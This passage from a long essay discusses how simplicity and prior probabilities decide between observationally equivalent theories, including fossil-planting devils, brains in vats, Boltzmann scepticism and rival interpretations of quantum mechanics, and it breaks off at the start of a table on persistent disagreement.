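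Alexander himself answers that palaeontology is more elegant because it requires fewer other strange things to be true. He avoids the word "simpler" because he has no exact definition of it. He compares the case to the Great Sphinx. Most archaeologists think the pharaoh Khafre built it, a minority favour the pharaoh Khufu, and a few enthusiasts credit Atlantis. The evidence that would settle the question may be lost. Alexander suggests that someone might still assign a probability of about 80% to Khafre, almost 20% to Khufu and one in a hundred million to Atlantis. If Egyptologists can dismiss Atlantis without a decisive test, they are already judging theories partly by their plausibility. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes a theory elegant.

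*The Devil Made Me Write This Post…* (2019), a reply to Alexander, shows how easily an appeal to simplicity can backfire. If there were a billion dinosaurs, palaeontology postulates far more individual things than a theory with one Devil. The reply recommends objecting instead that the Devil theory is too specific, since it gives no reason to choose Satan over Loki or aliens. If a thousand deceivers are equally plausible, each can have at most a thousandth of the probability that *somebody* planted the fossils. This objection works well against Satan in particular, but it does not change the probability that somebody planted them.

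A better objection to all deception theories is that they need the theory they compete with in order to make predictions. To place the next plesiosaur correctly, the Devil has to know where plesiosaurs would have lived and died, how their bones would have turned to stone, and which rocks would later have risen from the sea. A Devil theory written out fully enough to predict the next fossil therefore has to include palaeontology, plus a Devil who is able and willing to fake its results. If describing the Devil takes only 30 extra bits, Solomonoff's rule makes palaeontology about a billion times as probable as the Devil theory, at least in a programming language that wasn't chosen to favour the Devil.

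This objection relies on more than the rules of probability. The Devil theory denies that dinosaurs lived and holds only that the rocks look as if they had, so it isn't a special case of palaeontology. Ranking it below palaeontology also requires assuming that theories with longer descriptions should have lower priors.

The reply to Alexander also questions whether it matters which of two theories is true if they make the same predictions. It argues that people whose theories really make the same predictions should act alike, so a creationist who wants to cut funding for palaeontology must expect different observations. But two people can expect exactly the same fossils and disagree about whether digging them up is worth the money. Most people want to learn about ancient animals from fossils, and fossils made by the Devil would reveal nothing about those animals.

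### A cake inside the Sun

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example adds only one odd event to the world, whereas the Devil theory adds a new agent. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he imagines that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever see this cake, unlike the one that appears tomorrow. The centre of the Sun produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, so a one-litre cake would interrupt less than 0.3 watts of the Sun's total output of almost 4 × 10²⁶ watts. We can make the theories with and without the cake observationally equivalent by adding that every particle then returned to where it would have been anyway.

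Yudkowsky is arguing against verificationism, the view that a sentence has to be testable to mean anything. Its best-known defenders were the logical positivists, whose movement grew out of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s. According to Norton's *Logical positivism*, their criterion counted a proposition as meaningful only if it directly expressed experiences or could be deduced from them. Norton calls this extreme and notes that Rudolf Carnap, one of the movement's leaders, began to retreat from it within a decade.

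On the strict criterion, "a cake formed in the Sun" and "no cake formed in the Sun" are both meaningless. Yudkowsky thinks this is clearly wrong. We know what the Sun and a cake are, and atoms in the Sun could have been arranged into a cake, but they weren't. The first sentence is therefore meaningful and false, even though nobody can check it.

When Yudkowsky used the example in an earlier post, *No Logical Positivist I* (2008), several commenters objected that the positivists could have agreed with him. A commenter on *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a later discussion of that post, points out that positivism allows logical deduction. "Chocolate cakes rarely materialize spontaneously" is testable, and it follows that one probably didn't materialize in the Sun. A. J. Ayer, the best-known British positivist, required only that an observation be possible in principle. His example in 1936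 was mountains on the far side of the Moon, which nobody could see at the time. The centre of the Sun also meets that standard, because observing it is very difficult but possible in principle.

The commenters seem right about the history. But they also concede Yudkowsky's more important point, that we can have good reason to disbelieve something nobody can check. The particles in the Sun's core have vastly more ways to be a hot gas than to be a cake, so physics gives the cake a tiny but nonzero probability. We can reject the cake without any preference for simple theories beyond whatever led us to accept the physics. The Devil is a harder case, because no tested law gives the probability that a Devil would bury bones.

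*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) defends a stricter verificationism, which rules out the commenters' compromise. It claims that, outside mathematics, statements about what "really exists" mean nothing beyond the experiences they lead us to expect. It does not claim that the cake is absent. A model of the Sun with hydrogen at its centre in 2003 may be more convenient than one that leaves the centre blank, but on this view it is a mistake to ask which is real.

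### Light that has left the observable universe

The same question can arise without any odd event. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can ever affect us. The question is whether the photon stops existing at that point.

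Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't, for the same reason that we can reject the cake. We believe general laws because they fit what we can test, and those laws imply that the photon keeps going, so we don't need a separate belief about it. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". Believing that something destroys the photon after it leaves would be belief in an "additional invisible", which no evidence supports. He adds that the number of unseen things doesn't count against a theory, since a program that simulates one galaxy may need more memory to simulate a billion, but hardly any more code.

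One commenter objected that citing the conservation of energy against vanishing photons assumes the answer. Scientists accepted the law because it held in all the cases they had examined, and if photons vanish once they are out of reach, the law is false. The objection is fair, and it uses the cake theorist's trick, with "within our reach" in place of "until tomorrow". But the vanishing theory has an extra problem, because every galaxy has its own horizon. Astronomers in a galaxy farther along the photon's path could still detect it after it had left our reach, so a law under which it vanishes at our horizon would have to refer to us.

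The question could also matter in practice. Suppose people can launch a ship to a distant group of galaxies, and the colonists will be out of reach by the time they arrive. Whether the ship is worth building depends on whether the colonists will live happy lives, though nobody on Earth will ever know. *This Territory Does Not Exist* admits that altruism is hard to explain if other people's existence is a meaningless question, but notes that the same difficulty applies to helping a neighbour. That makes the position consistent but much harder to accept, because even everyday altruism becomes hard to explain.

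Yudkowsky advises leaving the prior probability of additional invisible entities unchanged, as Bayes' theorem requires when the Bayes factor is 1. This advice only helps someone who already assigned the Devil a low prior.

### Brains in vats

The usual philosophical example of complete deception is a brain in a vat. Scientists keep the brain alive, and a computer stimulates it so that it seems to see, hear and touch an ordinary world. If the victim tries to test whether they are in a vat, the computer can fake the result. The sceptic concludes that we have no good reason to think we aren't brains in vats.

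Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, answers that the vat theory explains our experience very badly. The bare theory is that a computer gives a brain experiences, without specifying which ones, and almost none of the possible experiences would resemble a life. To illustrate this, Huemer programmed a computer to make 200 images by filling a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, and all of them looked like static. With 16.7 million colours for each pixel, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits, and only a minute proportion of those images look like anything.

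The sceptic can reply that the scientists would choose the experiences, not pick them at random. So Huemer also considers what the scientists might be like. They might want to give the brain pleasure, a funny story or the sensation of purple. Their computer might be slow, and their program would probably have bugs. Only a narrow range of purposes, equipment and skill would lead to a bland life in the early twenty-first century without a visible glitch, though Huemer doesn't estimate how narrow.

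Perceiving a real world doesn't guarantee orderly experience either, because that world could have been chaotic. Huemer therefore adds to the ordinary theory the assumption that there are lasting objects which obey laws. He thinks this is fair because the vat theory also requires such objects, including the vat, the computer and the scientists. With that assumption, a person who perceives the world should expect orderly experiences, but a brain in a vat still has little reason to expect them.

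The obvious repair is to add to the vat theory that the scientists want to give the brain orderly experiences. The theory then fits perfectly, but

P(vat and orderly) = P(vat) × P(orderly | vat)

so the small probability that used to count against the theory's fit now lowers its prior. Suppose the two bare theories start out equally probable, and that orderly experience has a probability of 1/2 in an ordinary world and 1/1,000 in a vat. The odds in favour of the ordinary world are the same with or without the repair:

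| | Bare theories | "Orderly experience" added to both |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| Bayes factor | 500 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Posterior odds | 500 to 1 | 500 to 1 |

The same argument applies to the fossils. The Devil could have buried dragons, arranged bones by size, or buried nothing. Alexander assumed a Devil whose fossils match palaeontology exactly, just one of very many possible Devils. Huemer's example is a philosopher in Newton's day who suggests that God moves the planets directly and happens to choose paths that obey Kepler's laws. God could have moved them in countless other ways, or followed Kepler's laws until New Year's Day and then stopped. This argument is a better reason to reject such theories than elegance, because it explains why they are improbable.

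Huemer's argument still depends on priors. He spreads probability fairly evenly over the purposes that deceivers might have, and someone who expects deceivers to want realism will get a much smaller Bayes factor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated ones unless nearly all civilizations die out before they can run such simulations or choose not to run them. If most of those simulations are realistic, orderly experience is no longer surprising for someone inside one. Huemer accepts that his argument wouldn't defeat a theory whose mechanism could produce only experiences like ours, but he thinks we would treat it as a serious new theory of nature, as people eventually treated Copernicus's.

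### How much simplicity adds

Darren Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, asks how much support simplicity alone can give a theory. He sets aside Huemer's argument about fit by building a person's exact evidence into both theories, so the Bayes factor is 1. He then applies two arguments from Huemer's earlier paper, *When is parsimony a virtue?* (2009).

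The first begins from the fact that any phenomenon has a simplest theory but no most complex one, because a theory can't postulate fewer than zero things but can always postulate one more. Bradley applies this to layers of deception. At level 1, there are no simulated worlds. At level 2, someone builds a simulation full of deceived people. At level 3, some of those people build a simulation of their own, and so on without end. Because the list is infinite, the probabilities must eventually shrink, and Bradley thinks it would be arbitrary to give any level but the first the highest probability.

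That ranks the undeceived world first, but perhaps only by a small margin. Suppose level 1 has a probability of 10% and each further level has nine tenths of the probability of the one before. Then level 2 has 9%, level 3 has 8.1%, and the levels with simulations together have 90%.

Huemer's other argument is that complex theories come in more versions, so each version gets a smaller share of the probability. Suppose levels 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2, and Newton's laws may or may not hold in each universe. Level 1 has one universe and so two versions, with a probability of 1/4 each. Level 2 has two universes and so four versions, with a probability of 1/8 each. Any version of level 1 is therefore twice as probable as any version of level 2, but the two levels are still equally probable.

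Bradley concludes that simplicity favours the ordinary world only modestly and leaves scepticism as a serious alternative. This is compatible with Huemer's answer to the sceptic. If we write our exact experiences into the vat theory, the small chance that a deceiver would have chosen them should lower the theory's prior, as in the table above. Bradley's two arguments leave that out. So the best case against the vat theory rests mainly on how many other experiences a deceiver could have given us, and only a little on the extra vat and scientists. Bradley notes that Huemer is among the philosophers who have argued that simplicity matters in science but not in philosophy.

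### Boltzmannian scepticism

Hypotheses about devils and vats add something to accepted physics, but the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann found an argument that seems to lead from accepted physics itself to a sceptical conclusion. In *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, Dogramaci argues that we can't avoid this conclusion by appealing to simplicity.

If someone adds pepper to a salt shaker and shakes it, the grains almost always end up mixed, because there are far more ways for them to be mixed than separate. Physicists say that the mixed state has higher entropy. Boltzmann extended this reasoning to all physical systems. What we observe is compatible with an enormous number of exact arrangements of particles. If we treat those arrangements as equally probable and apply the laws of motion, we find that entropy will almost certainly be higher in the future, which is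 why ice melts in warm water.

But almost every proposed set of fundamental laws since Newton is symmetric in time: if the laws allow some sequence of events, they also allow the reverse. The same calculation therefore also implies that entropy was almost certainly higher in the past. A half-melted ice cube, for example, would probably have been liquid water an hour ago that partly froze by chance.

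To see why, suppose a box holds 1,000 gas molecules and we can see only 100 of them, all in the left half. If every arrangement is equally probable, the chance that the other 900 are also on the left is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. It is far more likely that the order extends no further than what we can see. By the same reasoning, a random fluctuation just large enough to produce our surroundings is far more probable than a whole universe that began in an orderly state. If our surroundings are such a fluctuation, there were no dinosaurs, and the fossils formed by the same kind of accident as the cake in the Sun. We could dismiss the cake because no evidence requires it, but we have to explain the order around us, and the usual explanation is even less probable than a fluctuation if we count this way.

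The standard solution is the Past Hypothesis, named by the philosopher David Albert, which says that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy. If it did, our ordinary beliefs about dinosaurs and the Big Bang are safe. But nobody observed the beginning, and if we give all arrangements the same prior probability, the Past Hypothesis remains very improbable even after we account for all our evidence. Dogramaci argues that to defend it we need a reason to give it a higher prior, and that the only plausible reason is its simplicity.

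In 2021 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen constructed a rival theory to test this. In Chen's theory, the universe began in its dead, fully mixed state, and the smallest sufficient fluctuation then produced our surroundings, with all the patterns that the Past Hypothesis would lead us to expect. We would then be living in a "Boltzmann Bubble" that will soon dissolve. Albert had argued that people who doubt the Past Hypothesis must also distrust the scientific records that support the laws of motion, and so undermine their own argument. Chen answers that the bubble may be a few centuries old, in which case physicists really did the experiments.

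Chen defines the bubble by referring to what the Past Hypothesis would produce, much as the Devil theory refers to palaeontology. He argues that this doesn't make his theory more complex, because complexity depends on a theory's content, not on how we pick it out. Dogramaci agrees. If we hear a noise and name its cause, the cause need not be more complex than the noise. This doesn't answer the objection to the Devil theory, because the Devil has to work out palaeontology, whereas nothing has to work out a history for a random fluctuation. Someone who measures simplicity by description length can still object that the bubble theory is the longer one if the shortest way to describe the bubble's patterns uses the Past Hypothesis.

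Dogramaci's own argument grants that the Past Hypothesis is simpler than the bubble, but tries to show that this creates a problem elsewhere. He defines the Future Hypothesis as the mirror image of the Past Hypothesis. Under it, the universe will be the same in a given number of years as it was that many years ago according to the Past Hypothesis. Dogramaci argues that because the laws are symmetric, the Future Hypothesis is just as simple and deserves the same high prior. But if it is true, entropy is at its peak today and will begin to fall. Omelettes will turn back into eggs, and adults will shrink into children.

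One objection is that we have watched ice melt, which the Past Hypothesis predicts better than the Future Hypothesis does. Dogramaci concedes this but points out that both hypotheses can be true, so the Future Hypothesis should be compared with its own denial. Given the Past Hypothesis, all our evidence, including the melting ice, fits equally well whether or not entropy will fall in the future, so the choice depends on the priors. And if we preferred the Past Hypothesis to the bubble because it posits low entropy at more times, we should prefer the Future Hypothesis to its denial for the same reason.

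Dogramaci sees three possible responses. We could allow any consistent priors, but then we couldn't criticize a flat-Earther's. We could extrapolate from melting ice and drifting smoke to the entire history of the universe, which he considers a flimsy basis for cosmology. Or we could deny that the laws are symmetric in time, for instance by adopting a version of quantum mechanics in which they aren't. He thinks the last option is the least bad, but he is uncomfortable settling a question of physics just to avoid scepticism.

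Simplicity may do better than this if one is careful about what counts as simple. If low entropy itself makes a hypothesis simple, then Dogramaci's argument works, and simplicity harms our beliefs about the future as much as it helps our beliefs about the past. But if a theory is simple because it adds few special conditions to the laws, then one low-entropy state is simpler than two. We don't need a further assumption to get high entropy in the future, because Boltzmann's argument already implies it, just as the laws of light imply that the distant photon keeps going. Suppose each special condition divides a theory's prior by 1,000. The Past Hypothesis alone then beats the combination of both hypotheses by 1,000 to 1. (The Future Hypothesis alone is also only one condition, but it fits the melting ice less well.)

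Someone could reply that "entropy is low at both ends of time" is a single condition. The philosopher Huw Price takes such a universe seriously. But the condition doesn't specify when time will end, and people who discuss such universes usually put the peak of entropy in the remote future. Our beliefs about the next few billion years would be in doubt only if the peak were close to today.

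## Rival accounts of quantum mechanics

Physicists agree on how to use quantum mechanics to predict the results of experiments, but after a century they still disagree about what happens in those experiments. Several of the rival accounts seem to make the same predictions, and all of them have serious scientific defenders, unlike the theory that the Devil buried the fossils.

### One particle and a detector

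Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wavefunction, which gives a number called an amplitude to each place where someone might find the particle. Suppose a particle is in a box with two halves, in the state

0.6 (left) + 0.8 (right)

A state that combines several possibilities like this is called a superposition. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude. So someone who looks for the particle has a 36% chance of finding it on the left and a 64% chance of finding it on the right.

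Amplitudes can be negative, unlike probabilities, so they do more than express our uncertainty about which half the particle is in. Suppose someone fires particles one at a time at a barrier with two slits. At some spot on the screen behind it, the amplitude for arriving through slit A is 0.1 and the amplitude for arriving through slit B is −0.1. With only one slit open, 1% of the particles land there. With both open, the amplitudes add up to 0 and none do, an effect physicists call interference. If each particle went through just one slit and the other made no difference to it, opening a second slit couldn't keep particles away.

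The Schrödinger equation describes how the wavefunction changes over time. A working detector goes from "ready" to "L" if the particle is on the left, and to "R" if it is on the right. The equation acts on each part of a superposition separately, so for the particle in the box it gives

0.6 (left, ready) + 0.8 (right, ready) → 0.6 (left, L) + 0.8 (right, R)

Now the detector is in a superposition too, yet anyone who reads it sees either L or R. The measurement problem is to explain why. (Schrödinger's version has a cat that lives or dies depending on the result.)

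Part of the explanation is uncontroversial. A detector affects the air and light around it, which then carry a record of its reading. This process, decoherence, makes interference between L and R far too small to notice. But both terms are still in the equation. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) thinks most physicists take the wavefunction to describe the particle itself while interference matters, and to describe our ignorance once decoherence has set in. He points out that switching between these interpretations works very well in practice but isn't consistent.

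### Four accounts of what happens

The **Copenhagen interpretation** grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s. On this view, the particle has no definite position until someone measures it, and the detector belongs to the world of classical physics. The measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" to either left or right, and the Born rule gives the probability of each outcome. Supporters disagree about whether the collapse is a physical event or just a change in what people know.

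Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the wavefunction never collapses, an idea now known as **many worlds**. A person who reads the detector joins the superposition:

0.6 (left, L, sees L) + 0.8 (right, R, sees R)

Each version of the person sees an ordinary detector reading, not a blurred one, and decoherence stops the two versions from affecting each other. Everett's followers call each of these independent parts of the quantum state a branch, or world.

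In **pilot-wave theory**, which Louis de Broglie presented in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, every particle always has a position. The wavefunction guides the particles through a second equation, which gives their velocities. The particle in the box was already on one side before the measurement. Afterward, the wavefunction still has both terms, but the detector's particles are in only one of them.

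**Spontaneous collapse** theories change the Schrödinger equation so that wavefunctions collapse at random, without any measurement. In the version that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber (GRW) published in 1986, each particle has a chance of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second of collapsing to a region about 10⁻⁷ metres across. A single particle would typically go 300 million years without collapsing. But in a detector with 10²³ particles, about ten million would collapse every second, and one collapse is enough to give the detector a definite reading of L or R.

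### Which accounts make different predictions

Many worlds and Copenhagen make the same predictions if the Copenhagen collapse is just a convenient step in a calculation. If collapse is a physical event, Copenhagen predicts no interference when the L and R terms are brought back together, whereas many worlds predicts interference. Nobody can bring the terms back together when a detector is involved, so the disagreement is testable only in principle.

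Pilot-wave theory matches both if the particles start out distributed according to the Born rule, because its equations preserve that distribution. *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) therefore describes it as making no new testable predictions.

Valentini (2024) disagrees in *The trouble with pilot-wave theory*, because the particles' starting positions aren't a law of nature and could have been different. In computer simulations, particles that start with another distribution usually drift towards the Born rule, much as hot and cold water mix and become lukewarm. Valentini argues that this process may have been incomplete at the largest scales in the early universe, which would have left less variation in the microwave background at those scales. Astronomers have reported such a deficit, but the data neither support nor rule out the form that Valentini's theory predicts.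 Particles that still break the Born rule could also carry signals faster than light. Those signals would reveal a preferred state of rest, which pilot-wave theory shares with Lorentz's ether theory. Pilot-wave theory's match with the other accounts therefore depends on an auxiliary assumption about how the universe began.

Pilot-wave theory also has rival versions. Adding an extra flow to the particles' velocities changes their paths but not the results of any experiment, as long as the flow carries as many particles into each region as out of it. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) concludes that the data leave the theory vastly underdetermined, and doubts that simplicity is a good guide to which version is true.

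*Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025) defends an experiment that might narrow the choice among rival accounts. The speed it reported for particles didn't match the motion that the standard pilot-wave equation gives them. But pilot-wave theorists can predict the same detector readings as everyone else, so the experiment counts against the standard equation only if it measured how fast the particles were really moving, which the theory's defenders deny.

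### Looking for spontaneous collapse

Unlike the other accounts, spontaneous collapse is something physicists can test now. Each collapse would jolt particles slightly, causing charged ones to emit radiation. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) looked for X-rays of this kind in a tank of liquid xenon built under a mountain in Italy to search for dark matter. In about four months of data from 2021, they found no significant excess above the expected background.

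They tested a later version of the GRW theory called continuous spontaneous localization, in which the collapse happens gradually. It has two adjustable numbers, a collapse rate λ and a length r. The expected amount of radiation depends on λ/r², and the new limit is

λ/r² < 0.003 per second per square metre

The values GRW proposed give 10⁻¹⁶/(10⁻⁷)² = 0.01, about three times the limit. The data disagree with those values by 9.1 standard deviations. The new limit is about 135 times as strict as the previous best.

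This result assumes that the random noise behind the collapses is equally strong at all frequencies. If the noise has no very fast fluctuations, it can't produce X-rays. According to *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026), collapse theories can easily be made consistent with the X-ray limits in this way. The best limits that don't depend on high frequencies come from cold atoms, tiny vibrating beams and the LISA Pathfinder spacecraft. They allow a collapse rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per second, about a million times what GRW proposed.

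Other experiments look for the loss of interference directly. *A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization* (2026) reports an upper limit of about 10⁻⁵ per second for r between 0.001 and 0.3 millimetres. This limit is much weaker, but there are fewer steps between the collapse and what the experimenters measure.

Removing the fast fluctuations is a repair of the sort Duhem described, and it adds another adjustable number to the theory. But the collapse rate can't be made ever smaller, as the mass of a nearly massless particle can, because if collapse were too slow it would no longer explain why detectors have definite readings. Aprile and colleagues mention a common requirement that a barely visible disc of graphene should collapse within about a hundredth of a second. Experiments can therefore reduce the upper limit on the collapse rate, while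 the need to solve the measurement problem sets a lower limit. Wallace expects that within the next few decades the whole class of theories may well be refuted or one of its members confirmed.

### Laws, variables and worlds

For the accounts that experiments can't yet separate, people often appeal to simplicity. The ranking depends on what one counts:

| Account | Laws | Added variables | Worlds |
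|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Schrödinger equation and a rule for measurements | None | One |
| Many worlds | Schrödinger equation, and perhaps a rule for probabilities | None | Many, with no definite number |
| Pilot wave | Schrödinger equation and an equation for the particles' velocities | A position for every particle | One |
| Spontaneous collapse | A modified Schrödinger equation with at least two new constants | None | One |

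Many worlds has the simplest laws of the rival accounts but the most worlds, and critics often say that this vast number of worlds violates Occam's razor. Yudkowsky replied in *Decoherence is Simple* (May 2008), applying his argument about the distant photon to quantum mechanics. On his view, only laws add to a theory's length, and the Schrödinger equation already produces all the branches, so a theory with only one branch needs an extra rule to remove the others. If that rule takes 50 bits to write down and changes no prediction, Solomonoff's prior makes many worlds about a quadrillion times as probable as the one-branch theory.

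This argument is strong against adding a collapse law that nobody has evidence for. It is weaker against people who use the wavefunction only to predict results. They are silent, in Sober's sense, about the other branches, so they don't need a rule to remove them.

Pilot-wave theory keeps the whole wavefunction, including the branches with no particles in them. Some critics say that it therefore contains many worlds, even though its defenders deny this. Defenders can reply that the wavefunction is more like a law than a physical object, so a branch without particles contains no people.

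### Do the extra worlds count against the theory?

Wallace argues that there isn't even an approximate number of worlds. A description that gives 100 worlds may give 10,000 if it includes finer detail, and the physics doesn't determine how much detail is right. Treating a theory as simpler because it has fewer worlds, whatever its laws, would therefore mean penalizing each world on the basis of an arbitrary choice of detail.

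David Deutsch and other supporters of many worlds compare it to Copernicus's astronomy, which also made the universe much bigger to simplify its laws. Aaronson rejects the comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. One important difference is that astronomers eventually measured aberration and parallax, but nobody has comparable evidence for branches in which a detector showed a different reading.

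### Where the probabilities come from

A more serious objection to many worlds is that the Schrödinger equation contains no probabilities. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of reading R and a 10% chance of reading L, and someone uses it ten times. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of readings, and according to many worlds, all of them happen. Only 11 have at least nine R's. If every sequence counted equally, the chance of seeing one of those 11 would be about 1%. The Born rule gives a chance of about 74%, and experiments agree with the Born rule.

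Everett's supporters therefore say that branches should count in proportion to their squared amplitudes, or "weights". Wallace identifies objective probability with weight, and thinks one can derive the link between probability and reasonable expectation from weaker assumptions than a single-world theory needs. Adlam (2023) argues in *Do We Have Any Viable Solution to the Measurement Problem?* that the theory gives us no reason to assume we are in a high-weight branch. Without that assumption, the experiments that persuaded people to accept quantum mechanics may not support it.

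A rival version of many worlds could give the detector weights of 10% for R and 90% for L. Both this version and the correct one imply that somebody sees nine R's and one L. If that is our only evidence, the Bayes factor between them is 1. To favour the correct version, we have to assume that *we* are more likely to see what happens in the heavier branches.

If the weight rule has to be an extra postulate, many worlds loses some of its advantage in simplicity. It may still be simpler than a theory of physical collapse, which needs the same probabilities and also a rule for when the other branches disappear.

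### Finding the observer

The last objection is that Solomonoff's programs must print one observer's data, and a program that only calculates the wavefunction of the universe doesn't do that. It also needs instructions for finding an observer in the wavefunction and reading off what that observer sees in one branch.

Having to specify the observer's branch doesn't by itself put many worlds at a disadvantage. To reproduce the results of 1,000 measurements that each had a 50% chance of going either way, a many-worlds program needs 1,000 bits to pick out the branch, a collapse program needs 1,000 bits to specify the collapse outcomes, and a pilot-wave program needs about as many to specify the particles' starting positions.

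But the many-worlds program also needs a rule that divides the wavefunction into branches and gives shorter codes to the heavier ones. That rule does much of what a collapse rule does. If each rule takes 50 bits, many-worlds loses its quadrillion-to-one advantage.

Yudkowsky's supporters could say that the instructions for finding an observer aren't part of the laws of physics, so they shouldn't count. That may be right if we want to know which laws are simplest. However, Solomonoff's method scores whole programs by whether they print the right data. It doesn't determine which parts of a program's calculation correspond to real things. A program could calculate every branch and print only one, and people could still disagree about whether the others exist.

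### Do the rivals really match quantum mechanics?

Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, argues that neither pilot-wave theory nor current collapse theories work everywhere quantum mechanics does, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed about pilot-wave theory. Both work for slow particles that interact through electric and magnetic forces. But most of the evidence for quantum mechanics also involves light or fast particles, which require quantum field theory.

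Wallace's simplest example is the blue sky. Air molecules scatter blue light more than red, and calculating exactly how much requires a quantum theory of light. Norton suggested to Wallace that classical physics already explains this. Wallace replied that the classical explanation treats molecules as perfectly reflecting balls, which they aren't, and that classical physics must follow from whatever quantum theory is true.

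Even experiments on slow particles usually involve light. In a typical two-slit experiment with electrons, each electron makes a flash when it hits a phosphor screen. Pilot-wave theorists say their theory only has to predict the final positions of things like pointers and ink marks, but to do that it has to describe the whole measurement from the electron to the pointer, including the flash. Wallace examined eight experiments that a leading defender of pilot-wave theory had used to explain quantum mechanics, and found that the theory couldn't yet reproduce any of them as described.

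In quantum field theory, it is hard to find something for the extra laws to apply to. In the theory of slow particles, position appears in the basic equations, and the positions of many particles together determine where a pointer is. But in quantum field theory particles exist only approximately, so a law about their exact positions would lack well-defined objects to apply to. What looks like a proton at low energies looks like many quarks and gluons at high energies, and even the electron's charge depends on the energy at which it is measured.

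*Relativistic QFT from a Bohmian perspective* (Nikolić 2022) describes a model intended to match all the measurable predictions of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. In this model, the electromagnetic field has a definite value everywhere, but electrons and atoms have no definite positions, and the tables and chairs we see are patterns in the field. The model has a preferred state of rest, but Nikolić points out that if its predictions match those of quantum field theory for one observer, they match for all observers, because the predictions of quantum field theory don't depend on the observer's motion.

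That answers people who think relativity rules out pilot-wave theory, but Wallace had set relativity aside. He worries that in field-based models the exact field may not track the readings of real instruments in the right way. He challenged his opponents to calculate how often electrons and positrons scatter off each other, including the corrections that make field theory difficult, and to follow the result through to the instrument's reading. Nikolić offers a proof of concept rather than such a calculation. *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic review, still describes relativistic versions of pilot-wave theory as initial steps.

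Other defenders say that quantum field theory is too poorly defined to set the standard, because its calculations produce infinities. Wallace answers that physicists have understood since the 1970s why they can ignore the short-distance details that cause these infinities. The philosopher Craig Callender suggests that one person may value a theory's wide reach while another values its clarity. Wallace objects that fitting the evidence is not just one virtue among many. Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's and works just as well for slow objects in weak gravity, but nobody concludes that the choice between them is underdetermined.

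Wallace seems right about the theories that exist today. A theory that gives no probability to what we see when we look at the sky has no likelihood to put into a Bayes factor. But someone confident that no version of many worlds can make sense of probability may reasonably expect a successful pilot-wave or collapse theory to be found later. Adlam accepts most of what Wallace says about field theory, and concludes that we may have no adequate account at present. Wallace had anticipated this conclusion, pointing out that the other theories would still be inadequate if many worlds failed.

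Wallace's argument also leaves one kind of underdetermination in place. Everyone who keeps the ordinary equations can use all of quantum field theory, including people who think the wavefunction only describes information. Wallace thinks their view fails because they can't say what the information is about without treating "measurement" as a basic idea. His objection is philosophical rather than experimental, and he admits that there may be other ways to read the same equations.

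### What physicists believe

In 2025 the journal Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published papers involving quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a meeting for the theory's centenary. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints Nature's report of the results. There were just over 1,100 responses, mostly from physicists:

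| Favoured account | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Information-based accounts | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Pilot wave | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | 4% |

In information-based accounts, the wavefunction describes what people know or expect. In relational quantum mechanics, it describes a system only in relation to another system.

At most about 7% of the people Nature contacted chose to reply, and about 400 of them favoured Copenhagen. If Nature contacted 15,000 people, then by Manski's reasoning about missing answers, the share who favour Copenhagen could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 95%. The true share is probably not near either end, but it could easily differ from the 36% among respondents. People who care about interpretation may have been more likely to answer, and only 20% of respondents who had done research on the foundations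 or philosophy of quantum mechanics chose Copenhagen. Experts do disagree, since more than 150 respondents chose many worlds and about 75 chose pilot-wave theory.

The disagreement doesn't seem to be generational. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the same answers down by career stage and found a variety of views at each.

People who chose the same account often meant different things by it. Of those who favoured Copenhagen, 29% thought the wavefunction was real and 63% thought it was only information about results. Of all respondents, 31% said an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 14% said it doesn't, and 48% said the question was meaningless.

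Only 24% thought their favoured account was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances. In the forum post *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, DrChinese lists the share of all respondents who were confident in each account: 6% for Copenhagen and 3% each for many worlds and pilot-wave theory. So only about one in six of those who chose Copenhagen were confident in it, compared with roughly two in five of those who chose pilot-wave theory. Copenhagen may be the usual default in physics, but most who chose it seem to use it without believing it is correct.

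## Why people with the same evidence keep disagreeing

Physicists who accept the same experimental results have disagreed about quantum mechanics for a century, while many other scientific disputes end within a few years. Bayes' theorem helps explain the difference.

Suppose a believer starts with odds of 4 to 1 for a theory, and a doubter starts with odds of 4 to 1 against it. They watch the same experiments, and each result is twice as probable if the theory is true:

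| Results so far | Believer's odds for the theory | Doubter's odds for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
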